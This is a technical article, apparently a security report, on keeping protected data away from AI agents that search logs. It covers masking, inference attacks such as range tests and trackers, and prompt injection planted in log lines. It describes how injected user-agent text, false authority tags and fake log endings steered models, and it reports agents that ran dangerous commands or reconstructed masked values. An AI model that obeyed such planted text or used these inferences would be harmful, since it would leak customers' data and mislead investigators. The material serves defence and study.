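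Filters can also break an investigation. Since version 10.0 they run before all other search-time operations, so later steps cannot use the hidden value. A step that looks up the country of an IP address would receive a hash and find nothing. Splunk's *READ THIS* page on downstream effects warns that if the filters for a field and for the record's text use different replacements, the field can end up with two values, which makes existing searches on it fail.

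Searching for a masked value can also mislead an agent. In Splunk's example, a search for `password=REDACTED` returns nothing because the index doesn't contain that word. The search has to fetch the records first and compare the masked value in a later `where` step. An agent that copies a hashed IP address from one result into its next search could therefore report that the address made no other requests. A separate problem is that the original value may still work as a search term. Splunk's *Limitations on using field filters in your environment* adds that filters don't protect the stored results of earlier searches.

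### An assistant that sees counts instead of records

Splunk has designed a stricter system for its LogServ App, which analyses logs from SAP business software. The app's assistant runs searches and shows the full results to the user, but gives the model only a summary. Splunk's *Privacy Tiers* describes three levels. In the default, Tier 1, the model learns only the number of rows and the running time:

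```
Returned 47 rows in 320ms.
```

Tier 2, which an administrator must switch on, adds the time range and a summary of each column. For text columns, the model receives the number of distinct values and the most frequent values with their counts. For numeric columns, it receives the minimum, maximum, average and sum. It never receives whole rows. A planned Tier 0 would send the Tier 1 summary to a model running on the company's own machines.

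In the payments case, Tier 1 would give the model the number of errors, 400, but not their contents. The model could search for each error code and compare the counts, or leave the engineer to read the table herself. Tier 2 would show that payments-api wrote nearly all the errors and that most messages began with "charge failed, card gateway returned 401". But it couldn't show which customers had which errors, because it summarises each column separately.

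Truncation would also keep the token in that message from reaching the model, but only by luck. Splunk's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2025) Compliance* says that Tier 2 cuts text values to 40 characters, which leaves less room for injected instructions. In the shop's record, the 40th character is the last digit of 401, so the token after it is cut. If the error handler had written the header first, the model would have received the token.

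Tier 2 masks personal data by column name. It covers columns with names such as `email`, `username`, `account` or anything ending in `_ip`, and can also mask host names. This is quick, but the model may write its own queries, which can rename columns. A query that renames `client_ip` to `source` would produce a column outside the listed patterns, and the documentation describes no check on where a column came from.

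Splunk's AI Assistant replaces sensitive values with tags such as `<redacted-4e4945f>`, and equal values get equal tags. According to the *AI Assistant* reference, the app computes a 32-bit hash with FNV-1a, a fast function not designed for security, and keeps seven hexadecimal characters, which allows about 268 million possible tags. The reference doesn't mention a key. If the hash doesn't use one, anyone with a staff list can hash every username and look for a match. In a company with 10,000 usernames, the chance that another username has the same tag as a given one is about 1 in 27,000. For IPv4 addresses, each tag corresponds to about 16 possible addresses on average, and knowing which networks the company uses would often narrow these to one.

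The app is written in TypeScript and gives search results and messages to the model different types, so the compiler rejects code that puts a result into a message without passing it through a summary function. This guards against a programmer's oversight, but the compiler can't check what a summary reveals. Splunk says that no event data reaches the model's provider, yet the frequent values in Tier 2 come directly from the events.

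There is no evidence yet of how well the assistant investigates under either tier. Splunk disabled the assistant's language model in version 0.0.5 while it reviews the design internally, so that version runs only prewritten searches.

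## Can an agent work out a value that has been masked?

Masking changes what a search returns, but the log store may still use the original value to decide which records match. If so, the agent can test a value it cannot see. Suppose the shop masks `client_ip`, and the agent searches for the failed payment at 23:41:07 with the added condition that `client_ip` is at least 128.0.0.0. The store returns the record with the address hidden. The match shows that the address is in the upper half of the range, because otherwise the search would have found nothing. This is an inference attack, which works out a hidden value from the answers to permitted queries.

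### How 32 answers reveal an IP address

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and a well-chosen range test settles one of them by ruling out half of the addresses that remain. The example record's address is 203.0.113.24, so the first eight tests give these answers:

| Is the first number at least... | Record returned? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Yes | 128 to 255 |
| 192 | Yes | 192 to 255 |
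| 224 | No | 192 to 223 |
| 208 | No | 192 to 207 |
| 200 | Yes | 200 to 207 |
| 204 | No | 200 to 203 |
| 202 | Yes | 202 to 203 |
| 203 | Yes | 203 |

Each of the other three numbers takes eight more tests, which makes 32 in all. In general, finding one value among N takes log2 N tests, rounded up.

Even with a limit of 100 calls a minute, the agent can work out one address in about 19 seconds. The addresses in all 400 failed payments take at most 12,800 tests, or a little over two hours. The shop's budget of 30 searches per task would stop the agent two tests short of identifying an address, but by then only four candidates would be left.

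Long random secrets are also vulnerable if a query can test part of them. The shop's token has 14 characters. If each could be any of 64, nobody could guess the whole token. But if the agent can search by the token's opening characters, it can find them one at a time. Each search can rule out half of the remaining possibilities for the next character, so the agent needs six searches per character and 84 in total.

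### Why counts, sorting and grouping leak too

The agent doesn't have to see any records, because a count of one or zero gives it the same information. A single query that counts the records for each possible first number of the address also reveals as much as all eight tests in the table, so four such queries could be enough.

Sorting failed payments by a masked `client_ip` shows which addresses are higher than others. An outsider who caused a failed payment from his own address could tell whether a masked address is above or below it. Grouping by a masked field shows which records share a value. Pseudonyms reveal this on purpose, but a constant such as `[IP]` should hide it. The minimum or maximum of a field over a single record is the field's value.

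Users can infer values hidden by the masking feature in Microsoft's SQL Server database. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, *Dynamic data masking*, the database shows every salary as 0 to a user without permission to see it. The user asks for employees who earn more than 99,999 and less than 100,001, and gets two names. In a post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, also titled *Dynamic Data Masking*, MadhumitaTripathyMSFT (2026) calls such inference expected behaviour, because the database still compares the real values. In its documentation, Microsoft recommends auditing all activity if users can write their own queries.

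But Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) describes the same protection as especially valuable when a company exposes a database to an AI agent through MCP. That is reasonable if the agent only fills in templates that never filter on a masked column, but an agent that writes its own SQL has the kind of access the documentation warns about. The post's example also leaves the last four digits of a US Social Security number visible, so 17 tests would be enough to find the five hidden digits.

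### Flaws in OpenSearch's field rules

On 1 August 2025, OpenSearch disclosed two flaws that let users reconstruct hidden values with range queries. The first affected masking rules on IP addresses and several types of location field. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rrmm-wq7q-h4v5* (2025), versions up to 2.19.2 masked these fields in the returned record but left the original values searchable. Users could also retrieve the location fields unmasked by requesting them through a separate search option.

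Miggo, a security company that examined the patch, traced the cause to the code that reads values from the index. Several functions in that code checked whether field-level security removed the field, but not whether a masking rule applied to it. OpenSearch fixed this in versions 2.19.3 and 3.0.0. For users who can't upgrade, Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-rrmm-wq7q-h4v5* (2025), a copy of the advisory, recommends removing the field with field-level security instead of masking it.

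The second flaw affected fields inside an object. Suppose the shop stored `email` and `ip` inside an object called `customer` and excluded `customer` from the agent's role. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2rjv-cv85-xhgm* (2025), OpenSearch removed the object from the results, but queries could still test the fields inside it. The flaw has a severity score of 5.7 (medium), and the same two versions fix it. The workaround in GCVE's *GHSA-2rjv-cv85-xhgm* (2025) is a second exclusion rule for everything inside the object, in this case `~customer.*`.

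An earlier flaw, CVE-2023-23613, involved a second copy of a field. By default, OpenSearch indexes text as separate words and also as one exact string, which it puts in a field whose name ends in `.keyword`. GitLab's *GMS-2023-118* (2023) says that rules excluding or masking the original field did not apply correctly to some queries that relied on the `.keyword` copy. The flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.3.7 and 2.0.0 to 2.4.1, and OpenSearch fixed it in 1.3.8 and 2.5.0.

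The advisory's workaround is to list the fields a role may read instead of the fields it may not. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-23613* (2023) recommends the opposite, "explicit exclusion rules", which are the kind of rule that failed.

In all three cases, OpenSearch hid the value where users read records but not in another place where queries could use it. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.opensearch.plugin/Opensearch-Security package* lists other failures that let searches bypass OpenSearch's access rules. These involved aliases, the indexes behind data streams and, in rare cases, two requests arriving at the same time.

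A related flaw in Elasticsearch versions before 6.8.13 and 7.9.2 could let some complex queries reveal that a hidden record existed, according to Vulners' *CVE-2020-7020*. Its severity score was low (3.1).

### What relevance scores reveal about hidden records

Elasticsearch also leaks information about hidden records, which Elastic documents as a limitation rather than a flaw to patch. A user can count the hidden records that contain a given term, and can also learn about them from relevance scores, because Elasticsearch calculates the scores from statistics that include hidden records.

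Search engines give rare words more weight than common ones, so a score depends partly on how many records contain the word. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, use this simplified formula for a word that appears once in a record:

```
score = 1 + log(N / (df + 1))
```

N is the number of records in the index, and df is the number that contain the word. Suppose a user can read two records that she wrote herself. One contains the word she is interested in, and its score for that word is s1. The other contains a random string that appears nowhere else, so its df is 1, and its score for that string is s2. Subtracting the first score from the second removes N:

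```
s2 - s1 = log((df + 1) / 2)
df = 2 × e^(s2 - s1) - 1
```

If the scores are equal, the word's document frequency (df) is 1, so only her own record contains it. If they differ by 0.69, df is 3, so two records she can't see also contain it.

Wang, Grubbs and colleagues tested the leak on Elasticsearch 2.3.4 with two users, Alice and Bob. The score of Alice's record fell when Bob added a record containing the same word, and returned to its old value when the team deleted Bob's records. The team separated the two users with filters rather than document-level security, but Elastic's warning describes the same effect.

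GitHub divided its search index into many parts, and the team needed 104 hours to place a record in each of 191 parts. They estimated that an attacker with 191 free accounts could then find the middle digits of a credit card number in under a day, if the attacker already knew the other digits. The version they tested is old, so the details may have changed, but Elastic still lists the limitation.

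Wang, Grubbs and colleagues say that removing the scores but keeping the results in order of relevance is probably not enough, because the order depends on the same statistics. Log investigations usually need records in time order anyway, so the shop's tool server can sort every search by time and return no scores without hindering the investigation much.

### How two permitted totals reveal one person's value

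Even if no query can test a hidden field directly, an agent can combine totals. Suppose the shop masks email addresses and requires every count to cover at least three customers. The 400 failed payments came from 300 customers, only one of whom has an address at example.com. If the agent can still filter by domain, it can count all failures (400) and then all failures outside example.com (397). Both counts satisfy the rule, but the difference shows that this customer had three failures.

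Database researchers studied this problem in the 1970s, when people wanted to publish totals from databases without revealing individual records. One response was to refuse to give totals that covered too few people or left out too few. If the shop required at least three customers inside the group and three outside it, it would answer only for groups of 3 to 297 customers, so it would refuse both counts above.

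In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed how to defeat such a rule with a condition called a tracker. A tracker, T, splits the customers into two large groups. If C is the condition that identifies one customer and q(X) is the total for everyone who satisfies X, then:

```
q(C) = q(C OR T) + q(C OR NOT T) - q(T) - q(NOT T)
```

The first two totals count the customer in C twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the last two removes everyone once, which leaves only the total for C. Suppose T selects email addresses beginning with A to M and covers 160 customers with 210 failures. The other 140 customers have 190 failures. Since m.keller@example.com is in the first group, the calculation is 210 + 193 − 210 − 190 = 3. Each total covers at least 140 customers, so the server would answer all four queries. Almost any condition that divides the customers roughly in half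 would work as a tracker.

### Tests on six data agents

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reconstruction works on agents that query databases. They prepared 350 attacks, 25 for each of 14 techniques, and ran them on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones, from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. The BigQuery agent supports only SQL, so it received 275 attacks.

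One technique used a series of permitted queries whose answers together revealed protected records. Another gave the agent a single goal and let it plan the queries itself. The table shows the success rates for both, along with one technique for each of the other seven kinds of vulnerability in the study:

| Vulnerability | Attack | Open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
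| Combined answers reveal protected data | Attacker chooses the queries | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| The same | Agent plans the queries | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |
| Database account has too many rights | Data contains a false claim of wider access | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent forgets its policy in a long session | Forbidden request follows many harmless ones | 0–64% | 0% | 24% |
| Agent does not check where data came from | Table field contains malicious SQL | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
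| Agent has no rule for conflicting sources | User uploads a forged policy document | 8–68% | 80% | 88% |
| One query can cost too much | Request leads to a huge scan or join | 4–60% | 24% | 12% |
| SQL and Python calculate differently | Request demands that both results match | 12–20% | 40% | Not tested |
| Chains of queries have no limit | Request opens many unpromising leads | 4–68% | 76% | 16% |

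Some of the low figures are misleading because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so the attacks never reached the database. A query that needed too much computation could also block an agent completely. In one case, LAMBDA tried to combine every row of one 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table of the same size. It could not cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes.

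The model made a difference. The team ran the reconstruction attacks on DB-GPT with four models:

| Model | Attacker chooses the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

The last three models rarely reconstructed a masked value when given the task as a single goal, but they were more likely to answer the separate queries, probably because each query looked harmless by itself. Each figure is based on 25 attempts, so one success changes it by four percentage points, and small differences mean little.

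These results show that the attacks can work, but not how much data they would expose in a real company. The study counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even if the agent recovered only part of a record. It also linked both reconstruction techniques to database accounts with too many rights, so tighter permissions might have stopped some of the attacks. Databricks' agent blocked most attempts and often cited a policy when it refused, but the test did not separate the effects of the agent's instructions and its access controls.

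The study recommends tracking what an agent has disclosed over a whole session, but does not test a defence.

### Refusing conditions on masked fields

The shop's tool server can let the agent retrieve a masked field but refuse any query that uses that field to filter, sort, group, join or calculate. The server already parses each query, so it can find every use of the field. It should treat a search that names no field as a search of all fields. Otherwise the agent could search for an address as an ordinary word in the record's text.

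This stops the 32 tests, but it also stops useful searches. According to OpenSearch's *Field masking*, users cannot search a masked field, even for words the mask leaves visible. If a rule masks only the email address in "User john.doe@example.com accessed the system", a search for "accessed" in that field finds nothing. In the shop, if tokens in the message field were masked this way, the agent could search for "401" only if the error code also had its own field.

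The restriction hinders investigators most when they have only one clue. Suppose another company warns the shop about an attacker's IP address. The agent can't check whether that address appears in the logs, even though the search might return only a single record.

A compromise is to allow exact matches but not ranges, prefixes or lists. Guessing an unknown IP address would then take an average of 41 years at 100 calls a minute, instead of 19 seconds. But this restriction does little to protect fields with few possible values. An agent could try all 10,000 usernames in a large company in 100 minutes. To prevent this, the tool server could accept only values that the engineer supplied or pseudonyms that the server has already given the agent. The server must get the engineer's values directly from her, because the agent's output could mislabel a guess as one of them.

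### Searching a masked copy

The shop can instead create a second index that contains only masked values and deny the agent access to the original. Range tests then fail because the second index does not contain the real addresses. OpenSearch suggests such an index for people who need to search partly masked text, since they can still find the visible words. Elastic recommends separate indexes when a role needs restrictions on both records and fields.

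This is the strongest protection against testing individual values, provided that the masking finds every copy and, unlike a plain hash, can't be reversed. It does not stop an agent from combining totals. The shop also has to decide what to mask before it knows what an investigation will need, and it needs roughly twice the storage if it keeps both complete sets of logs.

If the copy uses keyed hashes, the agent also can't tell which addresses share a network. The shop could add a masked network label to each record, or let a person search the original index when the agent gets stuck. Masking is probably worth this inconvenience when the agent reads logs written partly by outsiders.

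### Requiring a minimum group size

A minimum group size prevents the agent from asking directly about one person, but trackers can get around it. The minimum also hides rare events. If someone logged in once from another country with a stolen administrator account, that login would form a group of one, and the server would remove it from a list of logins by country while leaving the ordinary ones.

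A smaller minimum would hide fewer such events but protect less. The shop could exempt service accounts, because their records describe programs, not people. That would help in the payments investigation unless the attacker used a staff account.

### Checking the query history

Before answering a query, the server can check whether the new answer would reveal a protected value when combined with earlier ones. For totals, it can treat each answer as an equation. If x1 is the number of failures for the customer at example.com and x2 to x300 are those of the others, the first pair of queries gives:

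```
x1 + x2 + ... + x300 = 400
     x2 + ... + x300 = 397
```

The server can detect that these equations determine x1 and refuse the second query. It could detect the tracker in the same way. But it has to keep each user's query history across all tasks and agents, and account for the possibility that several users will combine their answers. The calculation is also harder when queries mix totals with other operations.

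A refusal can reveal a value. Suppose the agent learns that the highest number of failures among three customers is nine, then asks for the highest number among the first two. If the server refuses only when the true answer would expose the third customer, the refusal shows that the third customer had nine. To avoid this, the server must decide without using the true answer to the new query, so it will refuse harmless questions more often.

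The shop can also record all queries and look for suspicious patterns afterwards, such as repeated range tests on one masked field. It would need to record the queries themselves because OpenSearch's read history leaves out masked fields, on the grounds that the user saw only a hash. An ordinary investigation also narrows its searches step by step, so a strict alarm would often interrupt legitimate work. A 19-second attack would probably finish before anyone read the alert.

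### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any answer can depend on one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. The server adds random noise to each answer so that the results would look nearly the same with or without that person. Formally, a randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible answers:

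```
Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]
```

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the answers do not depend on anyone's data, so they are useless. If ε is 1, one person's records can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without them.

Each person changes a count of distinct customers by at most one, so the server can add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. If one person can change the answer by more than one, as with a count of failed payments, the server has to limit each person's contribution and increase the noise in proportion to that limit.

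The agent could average out the noise by repeating a query, so the server needs a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε. In the simplest version, the server adds up the ε of every query and stops answering when the total reaches the limit. The guarantee covers all the answers together, so it also limits what trackers can reveal.

Suppose the shop allows a total ε of 1 for an investigation and divides it equally among 30 queries. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of about 42. The agent could still see that roughly 300 customers had failed payments, but it could not tell whether one staff member or none had logged in from an unusual country.

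Using the whole privacy budget on that question would not settle it. If the agent at first thinks both answers equally likely, an ε of 1 lets it become at most 73 percent certain of either one. Releasing additional data about the same person without noise would break this guarantee, and a larger ε would weaken it. An investigator looking for one person's unusual login needs the information that differential privacy hides. Differential privacy is better suited to reports about large groups, such as how many customers each outage affected.

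## By what other routes can protected data reach the agent?

A guard covers only the searches that pass through it. Even if the shop rewrites, caps and masks every query the payments agent sends to the tool server, the agent may still find a customer's email address in a report someone saved last week, in a log store in another region, or in a file on the payments server.

### Saved reports and summary indexes

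Splunk applies field filters only while a search is running, so they don't protect stored results. This matters most for scheduled searches, which run with the report owner's permissions. If the owner is an administrator whose role is exempt from the filter, the saved report contains the real values, and anyone who can read the report can see them.

A summary index can leak values in the same way. It holds the output of a scheduled search, so that later searches can read prepared results instead of the original records. In Splunk's example, a filter replaces host names with a SHA-256 hash for everyone except administrators. An administrator sets up a scheduled search that fills a summary index, and a user with the restricted role `test` then searches that index. In shortened form, the user sees this:

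```
search_name=TestSummary
orig_host="test-mbp-571a7"
host=c1fe560f903b...
```

The scheduled search ran as the administrator, so it read the real host name and stored it under `orig_host`. When the `test` user searches the summary, the filter hashes `host` but does not change `orig_host`. The record then shows the hash beside the real name, so the user can recognise that computer wherever the hash appears. If the `test` role sets up the scheduled search instead, the search reads and stores the hash, and both fields show it.

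Splunk therefore recommends creating summary indexes under a restricted role and keeping two versions of a sensitive report, one filtered for general use and one unfiltered for privileged users. Filters can also change the contents of the prepared summaries behind accelerated data models. An administrator may exempt a role from the filters to keep these summaries accurate, but Splunk warns that this can expose sensitive data to everyone who can read them.

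An agent's commands determine which stored results it can reach. According to Splunk, the `savedsearch` command always runs a new search with the caller's permissions, even if the saved search is set to run as its owner. The `loadjob` command returns the results of an earlier search, so the shop should keep it off the agent's allowlist. Splunk's page on the tool server's Run Saved Search tool doesn't state whose permissions apply. Identity pass-through suggests that the tool uses the caller's, but an administrator should test this with a saved search that belongs to an exempt role. An agent can search a summary index without any special command, so the index allowlist has to exclude summary indexes that an exempt role created.

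### Data in other systems

Federated search lets one query read data in a separate system. According to Splunk's documentation, field filters can't protect sensitive fields in these remote data sets.

In the announcement of version 2.0 of Splunk's tool server, Radidiya says that a single SPL2 query can now span several federated providers, so an agent can investigate data outside the local system without a custom integration. The usual guardrails apply, but none of the ones listed for the query tool in Splunk's documentation masks fields.

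These documents suggest that an agent could receive values from a remote data set that Splunk would mask in a local one. This is an inference, because none of them describes it happening. The limitation also comes from documentation older than Splunk 10.6. According to Releasebot's copy of the 10.6 release notes, field filters are now generally available and on by default. The notes also list changes to federated search, but these concern how the connected systems verify each other and secure their connections.

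The shop can test whether remote data is masked by putting a made-up email address in a remote record and searching for that record through the agent's account. Until the address comes back masked, the agent's role should have no access to federated data, or the remote system should mask the data before storing it.

### Tokens in the tool server's own log

On 15 April 2026, Splunk (2026) disclosed that versions of its tool server before 1.0.3 logged users' session and authorisation tokens in plain text in `_internal`, an index of records about Splunk's own operation. Splunk rated the flaw, CVE-2026-20205, as high severity (7.2) and credited one of its employees with reporting it. NVD's *CVE-2026-20205 Detail* (2026) lists it under CWE-532, which also covers passwords in application logs.

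To read the tokens, a user needed access to the log files, access to `_internal`, or the capability for managing the tool server. By default, only administrators can search `_internal`, but identity pass-through lets an administrator's agent search it too. Splunk's documentation uses a count of `_internal` records as the example of an SPL2 query. An agent investigating a fault in the tool server would have good reason to search that index, which would bring other users' tokens into its context.

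Splunk fixed the flaw in version 1.0.3 and advises companies to restrict internal indexes to administrators. Upgrading doesn't remove tokens that are already in the index, so a company should also revoke any that still work.

### Keeping an audit trail without a second store of secrets

The shop still needs a record of what its agents searched, for example to reconstruct an incident or detect an inference attack. The easiest way is to log every request and response in full, but this would copy every secret the agent read into another index, along with the tokens in the request headers. The tool server should instead write a fixed list of fields:

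```
time:         2026-10-07T08:02:11Z
user:         engineer-12
task:         task-8841
index:        auth-logs
period:       2026-10-06T22:00Z to 2026-10-07T06:00Z
agent_query:  outcome = "failure" AND client_ip = [VALUE-7c1e]
added_rule:   account_type = "service"
decision:     allowed
rows:         2
record_ids:   88121, 88127
```

Queries can contain secrets too, because an agent that searches for an address or a token has to write it into the query. The tool server has already parsed the query, so it can replace sensitive values with a keyed hash before it records the query. An auditor who holds the key can hash an IP address and check whether anyone searched for it. The field names and operators stay readable, so 32 range tests on `client_ip` in 19 seconds would still stand out.

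The trail keeps the IDs of the records in the results instead of their contents, provided that the IDs don't contain personal data. An authorised investigator can use the IDs to fetch the original records until the shop deletes them after 90 days. After that, nobody can establish exactly what the agent read. A company that needs this evidence for longer could keep an encrypted copy, with a key that the agent and its users don't have.

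The agent should not be able to search the audit trail or the tool server's other logs, partly because outsiders may have written some of the text in them. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, copied header values from incoming connections into its own log without filtering them. An outsider could therefore leave text there for an agent to read later while debugging. Version 2026.2.13 cleans or shortens these values. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, reports no attack that used this flaw.

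### The agent's other tools

An agent that investigates faults often has other tools as well, and each can lead around the guards on the log store:

| Tool | How protected data could reach the payments agent | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shell on a server | It reads the log file from which the store gets its records | Run the agent on a machine without logs or saved credentials |
| Source code | It finds the log store's API key in a settings file | Remove keys from the code and replace any that were there |
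| Ticket system | It opens a ticket into which someone pasted a full log record | Mask tickets by the same rules as logs |
| Web requests | It uses a customer's bearer token from a log to open the customer's account | Mask tokens and limit which addresses the agent can call |

The bearer token is the most serious case because it gives the agent access that nobody at the shop granted. Once the agent has the token, no rule about log searches can stop it from using the token elsewhere.

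The coding assistant that leaked live passwords after collecting every variable on a PC had found those passwords through a tool that no log guard covers. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) describes another case, from 2025, in which an attacker planted a prompt in an editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt told the assistant to delete stored files, shut down servers and remove user accounts. An agent with enough access to do that could probably read a great deal too.

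*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling all of an agent's tools together. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool and data source, tracks how information moves between them, and applies policies to the whole path. At the shop, a policy could let the agent search auth-logs and make web requests, but block web requests once it has read auth-logs. SEAgent can also ask the user to decide.

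In Ji and colleagues' tests, none of the attacks succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. But the team assumes that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them, so the tests provide little evidence about an agent that tries a credential on its own initiative. They also define overstepping as any action beyond the smallest set needed to fulfill the user's request. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, as it is in most investigations.

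### Instructions hidden in log lines

Protected data can also leave through the agent, even when every search it makes is permitted. Suppose an attacker sends the shop a request whose user-agent string contains an instruction for any AI reading the log to add an image to its report, with customers' email addresses in the image's URL. If the agent follows the instruction, the engineer's browser requests the image when she opens the report, which sends the email addresses to the attacker's server.

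Tenable (2025), a security company, showed that a log line could manipulate Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google Cloud customers analyse their logs. Its researchers put a prompt in the User-Agent header of a web request, which Google's service then logged. When a user asked the assistant about the logs, it followed the prompt while writing its summary. Even a question about which cloud function had run most recently could trigger the attack. The user could see the injected text only by clicking "Additional prompt details".

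Tenable's demonstration ended with an attempt to phish the user. An injected line could also have made Gemini run unauthorised cloud queries, according to iHLS's *Researchers Reveal Three Hidden Vulnerabilities in Gemini*. Google had fixed the flaw by 30 September 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it. As part of the fix, Cloud Assist no longer displays malicious links, according to Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite*.

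It is less clear how often criminals use this method. In slides for the Black Hat security conference, Nakajima (2026) says that injections aimed at AI-based analysis have already appeared, but asks whether they realistically threaten security teams. One example in the slides is an instruction for the model to write a summary that ignores signs of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords.

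### How often models obey

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether injected text could distort a model's judgment. In each test they used 200 synthetic log records, 120 of which showed attacks. They added an instruction to each of those 120, in a field that an attacker could write to, then asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to classify the records, summarise them or recommend a response.

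An instruction to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as benign. A false claim of authority, such as a tag naming a security administrator, succeeded with 68 percent of the malicious records. When the task was to write a summary, text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict was the most effective method, succeeding 96 percent of the time. The model usually left out the attack or played it down without calling it benign, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

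Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences: marking each field as untrusted data, combining that marking with a filter for suspicious phrases, and restricting the model to fixed answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6 percent without a defence to 11.8 percent with fixed answers. But this average includes direct commands and fake encoded text, which almost never worked even without a defence. The rate for attacks using false authority or imitation log text fell from about 50 percent to about 24 percent.

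Shah gave the models tools as well. He placed 32 malicious entries in logs and other records on Amazon's cloud service, many of them disguised as repair instructions from a company manual, and asked eight models to investigate. Each model saw every entry five times, and the test software intercepted any commands before they could run. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model tried to run a command:

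| Model | The injected command | Any dangerous command | The injected command, when told not to apply fixes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.0 |

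Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied an injected command, but it wrote a dangerous command of its own in about a fifth of attempts on malicious logs. It wrote none on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote dangerous commands in 18 percent of attempts on harmless logs, slightly more often than on malicious ones, so these commands may have had little to do with the attacks. Llama wrote them in 44 percent of attempts on harmless logs, so an agent that treats a log as a list of tasks is dangerous even without an attacker.

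Three tools that scan text for prompt injection missed almost all of the 32 entries. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier each detected one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. All three recognised the same text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. Telling the models not to apply fixes worked much better, although Llama still followed the injected command in 30 percent of attempts.

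Shah ran these tests in April 2026, and newer models may resist the attacks better. The agents could run any command, which many companies would not allow. Shah points out that an agent with read-only tools can't run an attacker's code, but it can still put customers' data in its report.

### Designs that limit what an injected line can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable protection. They propose restricting agents so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action after an agent reads it. Most of their designs can apply to log searches, though they hamper the investigation somewhat.

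An **action selector** chooses from a list of prewritten actions and never sees the results. At the shop, the model would pick a query and the engineer would read the records herself, so log lines can't influence the model, but it also can't follow up on what the search found. The default tier of Splunk's LogServ assistant comes close to this design.

A **plan-then-execute** agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data. An injected line can't add a call, but it can change the content of one, such as the text of an email to the engineer. The payments agent would also have had to plan its search of audit-logs before it knew when the gateway account had last logged in, and that login time made the search worth doing.

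With **code-then-execute**, the model writes a program that makes the tool calls. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' version for agents that query databases, only the program handles the results. The program could count the 401 errors for each service and draw a chart. But the model can't judge whether the data answers the question, so it can't improve its query.

A **map-reduce** design gives each record to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a value from a fixed list, such as "credential rejected", "timeout" or "other". Ordinary code then counts the answers. A malicious line can only cause the model to misclassify the record that contains it. However, the 400 failed payments would need 400 model calls, and an unfamiliar fault would be counted only as "other".

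The **dual LLM** design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take from the programmer Simon Willison, allows more of the investigation to continue. One model has tools but never sees log text, and another reads log text but has no tools. If the second model finds an account name in an error message, it stores the name in a variable, `$ACCOUNT`. The first model can then request a search of auth-logs for `$ACCOUNT` without seeing the name, which ordinary software inserts just before the search runs.

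An injected log line can't instruct the model that has the tools, but it can make the model that reads the logs store an administrator's username in `$ACCOUNT`. The tool server therefore has to apply its guards after the software replaces `$ACCOUNT` with the stored value. The model that reads the logs can also put an attacker's text into a report, which could mislead the engineer or another agent.

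Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these designs with ten case studies, in which they discuss security and usefulness but do not measure how many tasks an agent would fail. For routine checks that run unattended, the shop could use map-reduce or an action selector. For open-ended investigations, it will probably want an agent that reads log text freely. That agent should have no way to send data out. It should not be able to make web requests or post publicly, and the shop should display its reports as plain text without images or links. Asking the engineer to approve each action would be a weaker safeguard, because tired reviewers approve things they should not.

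Masking limits what an attacker can steal through an injected line. If the tool server has already replaced the email addresses and tokens, the agent can leak only labels such as `customer-17` and `[TOKEN-5]`, which are of little use without the server's table. But masking doesn't prevent the injection, because the detectors look for secrets and an instruction in plain English contains none. The server can't simply hide the fields that outsiders write, because investigators often need the error message and the user-agent string as evidence. An injected line could therefore still cause the agent to report a break-in as harmless, even if every customer's address is masked.
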